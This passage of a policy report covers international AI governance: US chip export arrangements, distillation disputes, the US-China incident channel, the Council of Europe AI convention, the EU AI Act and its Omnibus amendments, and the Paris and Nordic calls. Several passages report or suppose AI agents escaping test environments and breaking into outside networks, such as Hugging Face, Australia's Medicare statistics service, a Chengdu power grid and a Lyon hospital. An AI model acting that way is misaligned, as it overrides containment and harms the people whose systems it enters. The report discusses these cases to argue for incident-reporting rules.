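In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. It also promised to formally rescind and replace it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The Trump administration then made separate arrangements with governments and companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. These chips have more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each company was allowed more compute than the old default allowed a whole country. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The Emirati government had earlier promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home.

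The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, offers foreign buyers complete AI systems. A group of American companies proposes a package of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. If the Commerce Department selects the package, federal agencies can support its sale with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the program is meant to secure American dominance by getting other countries to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. A health ministry could get a working system much sooner through the program than through the UN's proposed fund, but changing suppliers later would be as hard as with a complete Chinese package.

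Pax Silica, a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to data centres. India and the United Arab Emirates, which both stayed out of WAICO, joined the partnership in early 2026. At its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg also criticised "digital sovereignty", by which he meant trying to build and control every layer of the technology at home. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. This offers much more to Japan, which makes materials and machines that every chip factory needs, than to a country with no chip industry and few researchers.

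| Arrangement | What the buyer gets | What the buyer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule (abandoned) | up to 100,000 H100s per country | a cap, plus government security commitments for the second 50,000 |
| Gulf licences | up to 35,000 of the newest chips per company | security and reporting duties; for the Emirates, investment in the United States |
| American AI Exports Program | a complete system, with possible federal finance | American technology and the standards built into it |
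| Pax Silica | closer ties with other suppliers | cooperation on supply chains and a preference for light regulation |

Unlike the summit declarations, US export controls are binding, and an exporter who wilfully violates them can go to prison for up to 20 years. But almost all the duties fall on exporters and buyers. The US government does not promise continued supply to a country that has met its conditions, and the rapid changes to foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026 show why a buyer might want such a promise.

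### Chips and model outputs for China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips being exported. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the US government tightened the restrictions shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Chinese buyers therefore probably face stricter terms now. The leaders did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls at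 the meeting, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Security alone does not explain an export licence that requires the seller to pay a quarter of its chip revenue to the US Treasury. If a chip would help the Chinese army, the payment does not make it less dangerous. The administration could answer that selling second-best chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. That argument is coherent, but it is mainly about competitiveness.

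Besides acquiring chips, a developer can gain capabilities through distillation, which means sending a strong model a large number of questions and training its own model to reproduce the answers. This takes far less research and compute than reaching the same level independently. By May 2026 Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

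Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. American companies themselves trained on vast amounts of text and images without asking the people who made them, which weakens the companies' complaint about fairness but not the government's complaint about security.

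The dispute also affects countries outside it, because many of them use open-weight Chinese models. If those models gained part of their ability by distilling American ones, poorer countries are getting American advances for free, and a successful crackdown on distillation would slow this. American companies would also have to check their customers more closely, and an honest start-up in Lagos would have to pass the same checks as a front company for a Chinese laboratory.

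### The case against global governance

On 23 September 2026 France convened the first UN Security Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he had told the Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". His later statement at least allows for dialogue.

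The administration has given fairly consistent reasons for rejecting global AI governance. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by CSIS, the administration objected to "burdensome regulations", to cultural agendas at odds with American values, and to growing Chinese influence over international bodies. In September 2026, Trump more bluntly called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026)).

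The case is stronger than these slogans suggest. UN negotiators took eleven months just to agree how a panel and an annual meeting would work, and AI models can change a great deal in that time, so a treaty threshold might be out of date before it entered into force. Verification is also lopsided. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers would probably expose an American company that broke an agreement, but the Chinese state has far more control over what the public learns about a data centre, so the same rule could restrain only one side.

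Another worry is concentrated power, because a body that licensed AI for the whole world would give governments that censor their own citizens a say in what everyone else may build. If one national regulator makes a mistake, people can see that others are doing better, but a world regulator would make the same mistake everywhere. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 speech, adds that the United States will lead in AI in perpetuity, a claim that may please an American audience but gives other countries no reason to agree.

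These arguments are good ones against a world licensing authority, which few governments have proposed, but much weaker against a shared threshold for dangerous capabilities or a duty to report accidents. If breaches are hard to detect in China, that is also a reason to negotiate inspections. The United States itself tries to govern AI abroad. CSIS describes spreading American technology as Washington's preferred way of setting standards in practice. A country that buys a complete American system takes on rules it had no part in writing. Washington therefore seems to object more to giving other countries an equal voice in AI governance than to governance across borders.

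### Replies from outside

When the Diffusion Rule appeared, the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. It was asking Washington to trust all 27 members, and had no general objection to a system based on trust.

China objects to the system itself. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" that would "safeguard common security" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). When asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a ministry spokesperson replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China can easily support UN rules that the United States is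 certain to oppose. China also denies materials to others when it suits its interests. In response to American tariffs in 2025, it imposed export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Another objection is that export controls speed up the growth of rival supply chains. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 per cent in four years. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to try a weaker Huawei chip with less mature software. If it can't buy Nvidia chips, it has to buy from Huawei, and its money and technical complaints help Huawei improve its next generation of chips. Huawei may later export those chips to countries whose requests for American chips Washington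 has refused or delayed.

Nvidia has a financial stake in this view because the controls reduce its sales. China had also been subsidising its own chip industry for years before the controls began. The controls probably did speed up that industry's development, though it is hard to say by how much, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on timing. Suppose the controls halve China's compute until 2032, but also enable it to do without American chips in 2032 instead of 2037. That exchange makes sense for someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2032, but not for someone who expects a long competition for markets.

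Export controls also create work for third countries. Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East, calls the success of existing chip controls questionable and thinks Washington may respond with stricter ones. He mentions an American investigation into allegations that DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. A trading hub like Singapore has to police resales to enforce a policy it did not make, or risk losing its own supply of chips.

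### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump and Xi first agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, and the leaders announced the outcome after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' readouts.

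| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese readout does not use it. The difference may be harmless, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In a dispute, however, an American official could argue that the channel covers only the most advanced systems.

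A larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what should follow an alert. The agreement names the two parties but has no threshold, check or penalty. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations who said time had been very short and the two sides would take up specific issues in November. It argues that they should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report.

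Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a power company in Chengdu. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. If an American official calls within the hour, admits that the agent is American and explains how to block it, China has a reason not to retaliate. But the warning also reveals what the agent can do, and Chinese officials may suspect that the claim of an accident is a cover for spying. They would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, which the company might regard as secret.

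The Center on International Cooperation describes a UN Scientific Panel brief on a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation could start with sharing non-sensitive technical information.

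The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar gap. They set up their hotline in 1963 but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidental or unexplained incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In February 2023, Chinese officials declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis.

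### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

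Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. In a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption to the commentary still described the next round as due that month. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the session, or officials may have met without publicity.

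The military principle is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "involved" also covers an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute, and there is no public sign of a way to check compliance. The meeting also did not change American policy on global rules. Trump restated his opposition to them the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

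### Common security in miniature?

The channel meets one of Palme's tests well, because the United States and China kept negotiating during their other disputes. The American agencies made their distillation accusation in the same month that the two countries agreed on the channel, and the new chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent describes the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstanding, which is close to the language of common security.

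The channel fails his tests of parity and restraint, because neither the United States nor China has limited any capability. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times report. In the security dilemma, the channel might stop an escalation that begins with a misread accident, but it would not stop a race that both sides enter because being ahead is an advantage.

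The channel provides common security only against accidents, and only for the United States and China. It is still worth having, because a false alarm between the two leading AI powers could do enormous damage and a working channel costs almost nothing. If the first few alerts prove truthful, they may also give each government some reason to trust the other on larger matters.

Third countries would benefit if the channel prevented a war or a runaway agent, but the readouts give them no right to a warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September, about three months later. Australia is a close American ally and was among the 18 countries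 that BIS trusted most under the Diffusion Rule. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese database while the channel was operating, China could have expected a prompt alert. Australia would have to rely on its general friendship with the United States, and Kenya would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

The leaders agreed to build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Fairness here means that two great powers treat each other as equals, and does not include access or a voice for anyone else. Yuyuan Tantian, however, says that the talks should let more countries be heard. As a modest first step, both governments could promise to warn any state whose systems an escaped model has entered. This would not need a UN body, so it should be compatible even with Kratsios's position.

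## Binding European law: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

European governments have turned some of these goals into law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it, but too few have done so for it to take effect. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and already binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU.

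Both laws mainly protect people rather than states, so they are close to the concept of human security. EU leaders have come to worry that rules like these hold back European companies, and in July 2026 they postponed a large part of the Act.

### What the convention asks of states

The treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which means it sets out general duties and governments can add more detailed agreements later. Most duties in the official text (Council of Europe, 2024) begin with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain". The duties are binding because of the word "shall", but each government chooses its own measures and, under "maintain", can count laws it already has.

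The first paragraph of Article 10 requires governments to have measures to ensure that AI respects equality and existing bans on discrimination. If a welfare system wrongly flagged one ethnic group for fraud, Article 14 would also entitle the people affected to a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision. In the second paragraph of Article 10, governments undertake to overcome inequalities "to achieve fair, just and equitable outcomes". This commitment goes no further than a government's existing human rights obligations, so Kenya, for example, could not use it to ask Germany for a share of AI's benefits, such as compute.

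Article 16 of the convention requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each government must also consider whether to ban uses it thinks incompatible with human rights, but it may decide not to. The article sets no compute threshold and lists no dangerous capabilities.

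Article 3 sets the scope, and it removes a good deal:

- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, are fully covered.
- For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", but it may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time.
- Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law and democratic institutions.
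- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights.

The convention applies when police use facial recognition to find shoplifters. If an intelligence service runs the same software on a crowd of protesters, and the government calls this national security, the convention's duties on risk management and complaints no longer apply. The protesters can still rely on older human rights treaties, and defenders of the exemption argue that few states would have signed without it. But the convention adds almost no safeguards against surveillance in the name of national security, which is where dissidents most need protection from the state.

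Norway, the EU and Ukraine have already made different choices about private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies, and the EU said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

The convention is legally binding, but its duties are fairly inexact. Each government must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the member governments can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone.

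### One ratification out of five

By 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, the convention had 21 signatories, comprising 20 states and the EU (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had earlier approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification in late October.

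The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The fifth ratification starts a three-month wait, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after that wait ends. Even if four states had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

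Fifteen of the 20 states that signed belong to the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Georgia has signed both this convention and China's WAICO agreement, so at least one government sees no conflict between them. The United States signed under the Biden administration and looks unlikely to ratify under a government that rejects global AI governance.

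Countries outside the Council of Europe can join the convention, but those that did not take part in the negotiations face extra conditions. They have to wait until the convention is in force, and then need an invitation to which every existing member has agreed. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part, none of them African. Kenya could eventually join, but only by accepting a text that other countries wrote. The convention is therefore less open than the phrase "globally applicable legal framework" in its preamble suggests, and BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty* omits these conditions when it describes the convention as open to any country.

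### Which models the AI Act singles out

The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, from chatbots to medical devices. Among developers of general-purpose models, it places the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

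A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces (tokens) it trains on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. Yet V3 competed with some of the best models of its day, so compute is only a rough guide to capability.

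The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users or level of autonomy, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* sets out. It can also change the threshold.

In 2024 the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. The duty is differentiated, but the same threshold applies to everyone. It also doesn't seem to favour European companies, since by outside estimates Mistral, the best-known European developer, had passed it by 2024.

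### What the largest developers must do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Under Article 55, in the version on Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it must also:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
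- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million under California's law.

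Terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" are vague. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants. Its safety chapter requires developers to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, write a safety framework, and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. In most cases they must also let outside evaluators test the model.

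Much of this repeats what companies promised at Seoul, but a regulator now reads the results. The code remains voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta. A developer that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the Act's text as reproduced in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*. A company that signs can still be found in breach, because the code does not create a legal presumption that it has complied.

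### From a recital to a report

An EU law begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its aims without creating duties. The duty to report incidents, for example, turns an aim in the recitals into a document that a company must file.

1. The first recital states the general goal, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. A later recital, number 115, applies the goal to powerful models. If a model causes a serious incident despite efforts to prevent it, its developer should report what happened and what could be done about it.
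3. Article 55 changes "should" to "shall" and requires the report "without undue delay".
4. The code turns that phrase into deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. A company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

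Suppose a company learns on 1 March that an AI agent it sells in Europe has broken into a Lyon hospital's network and copied patients' records. By 6 March it must send the AI Office a first report with the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

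| Element | Convention, Article 16 | AI Act, incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | governments that have ratified | developers of models with systemic risk |
| Verb | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | "shall" report |
| Quantity | none | every serious incident |
| Deadline | none for the measures | two to fifteen days under the code |
| Check | periodic reports to other governments | AI Office |
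| Sanction | none | up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

The code is voluntary, so missing its five-day deadline does not by itself break the Act, but the company would find it harder to argue that it had reported without undue delay. The reporting duty is still far more exact than anything in the summit declarations or the channel between Washington and Beijing.

The Act's reporting duty has two gaps. The report goes to European authorities, who have no duty to pass it on to other countries. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. An OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a French database instead, OpenAI might have been able to argue that the reporting duty did not apply. This second gap will grow if developers keep their most capable models for internal use.

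### How competitiveness entered

Competitiveness was already an issue before the Act was adopted. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly out of concern for companies such as Mistral. Their proposal failed, although the code of practice retains part of the idea.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, raised the worry again in *The future of European competitiveness* (September 2024). He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had missed the digital revolution, and that it risked missing AI too. He called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, a more unified market and simpler rules. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital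 networks. A large American company can spread the cost of complying with these laws across a much bigger business than a European start-up can. A year later, Draghi suggested pausing the Act's rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were clearer.

The AI Act cannot have caused the gap Draghi described, because it had been in force for only a month when he published his report. His argument is more convincing as a warning about the future, and even then regulation is only one of the causes he lists, along with expensive energy and scarce capital. Von der Leyen (2026) told French employers in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* that Draghi had "paved the way" for her policy as Commission president. She put the savings from 12 packages of simplified laws at about €17 billion a year, roughly 2 per cent of the investment Draghi had called for.

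### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it removed

One of those packages included the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on many high-risk systems were due to apply. A high-risk system is one that could seriously affect someone's safety or rights, for example by ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

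| Duty | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments for new AI ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

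Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) also lists a delay to August 2030 for systems that public authorities use, but the original Act already set that date for older systems. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

Legislators justified the delay by saying, correctly, that the technical standards setting out how companies should comply were late, as were many of the national authorities. They also had competitiveness in mind. According to the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" when the Council adopted it.

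Other changes go beyond delay:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must take measures to support this, but need not guarantee any particular level.
- Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028, so this duty has moved and should not disappear.
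- AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger people.
- The Commission lost its power to give the code of practice general validity across the EU, which could have made it more than a voluntary text.

The delay also exempts some systems beyond the new date. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before then does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless it later changes the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, though under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Software changes often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption. Until then, the seller saves money while job applicants bear the risk. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

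Legislators made the Act stricter in two other ways. They banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for this or lacks reasonable safeguards against it. They also gave the AI Office new powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, but they cannot enter premises elsewhere, such as a laboratory in California. Participants at Seoul had not accepted any comparable powers.

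### The Paris appeal of December 2026

The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The same day, the French presidency (Élysée) published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Less than a month earlier, it had published the separate *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens backed the December initiative. President Emmanuel Macron said of the race with the United States and China that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, plan to build computing capacity in Europe, and other members of the group plan large centres for chip design. The French presidency, which is promoting the eight companies' projects, estimated that they could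 add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035.

Von der Leyen described the problem partly as one of security. She said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and Europe should invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest". Her concern is understandable, since the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped 17 EU members' access to American chips. But security here means Europe having its own supply, which does not make a country without chip factories any safer, and such an appeal creates no legal duty towards anyone.

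Some 80 companies also presented about 30 further projects, together worth more than €3 billion. The UN Secretary-General has sought at most that much for his Global Fund for AI, which still has no publicly known donor. European leaders seem able to find partners for AI investment when the returns stay in Europe.

### Rules without a vote

Suppose a company in Nairobi sells software that ranks job applicants, and a Spanish hotel chain wants to buy it. From December 2027 the Kenyan company will have to document its data, manage risks and allow for human oversight to European standards. No Kenyan voted for the European Parliament or sat in the Council. The rules may also affect Kenyans who never deal with Europe, because a global company often finds it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest rules than to build several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

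The EU has about 450 million consumers and can change what OpenAI builds, while Kenya, acting alone, probably cannot. The usual reply is that every country sets rules for its own market, nobody has to sell there, and Kenya may regulate European companies in the same way. This is formally fair, but it doesn't give Kenya the same influence.

A better reply is that other countries gain protection without paying for it. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons takes specialists, and few governments employ them. If the AI Act requires a developer to run these tests before selling in Europe, a clinic in Mombasa that uses the same model also benefits, and Kenya doesn't have to pay for a regulator.

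How far EU safeguards protect people outside the EU depends on whether they are built into the model or added around it. If the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, that training applies wherever the model is used. Filters and age checks are easier to switch off by region. A company could obey the ban on sexual deepfakes by blocking European users and keep selling the same tool in Kenya. Developers also assess risks at EU level, so they have no duty to find out whether a model that refuses a request in French will comply with it in Swahili.

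The protection can also reduce access to models outside the EU. A developer might decide that the duties on open-weight models above the threshold are too heavy and keep its next model closed, and start-ups in Nairobi that had used its earlier models for free would then lose out. So far, withholding models has mainly affected Europeans. When Meta held back some of its models from the EU in 2024, users elsewhere could still download them.

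The complaint is therefore fairly weak against the duties on general-purpose models, which burden a few rich companies and protect many people who had no vote. It is much stronger against the high-risk rules, which also burden small exporters and protect mostly people in Europe. The Omnibus has eased that burden for now, though the Nairobi company had no say in that either. If it had already paid lawyers and engineers to prepare for August 2026, it spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary, which put it at a disadvantage to any competitor that had not prepared.

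## The Paris Call and the call for control of frontier models

The EU's incident-reporting rules bind only companies that sell AI in Europe and largely leave out models that developers are still testing. In autumn 2026, two groups of governments published voluntary texts with a wider reach. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. In both texts, shared security means protection from the most capable models, whoever builds them.

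Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, and made most of its firmer promises. The signatories begin by reaffirming an interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but commit to very little that would make it so. Several governments had warned at the UN in September that safety could become a reason to exclude others.

### The Security Council briefing

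In mid-2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. By September, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also said that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea, and President Trump called the claim that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

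France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and convened the briefing of 23 September. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why a mostly commercial technology belonged on its agenda. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can serve hostile as well as peaceful ends.

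Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and control them. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to evaluate and verify what frontier models can do.

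Xinhua reported that the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and said that any dialogue should be between governments, which would exclude a text that companies also sign. The United States opposed a pause, and China asked for equal weight for development and security.

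### What Finland and Norway asked for

Two days before the briefing, 22 leaders had put their names to a one-page appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
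2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution.

The first request is a little confused because it asks companies for mandatory testing, which only legislators can impose. The second request, which is addressed to governments, does not mention a testing law.

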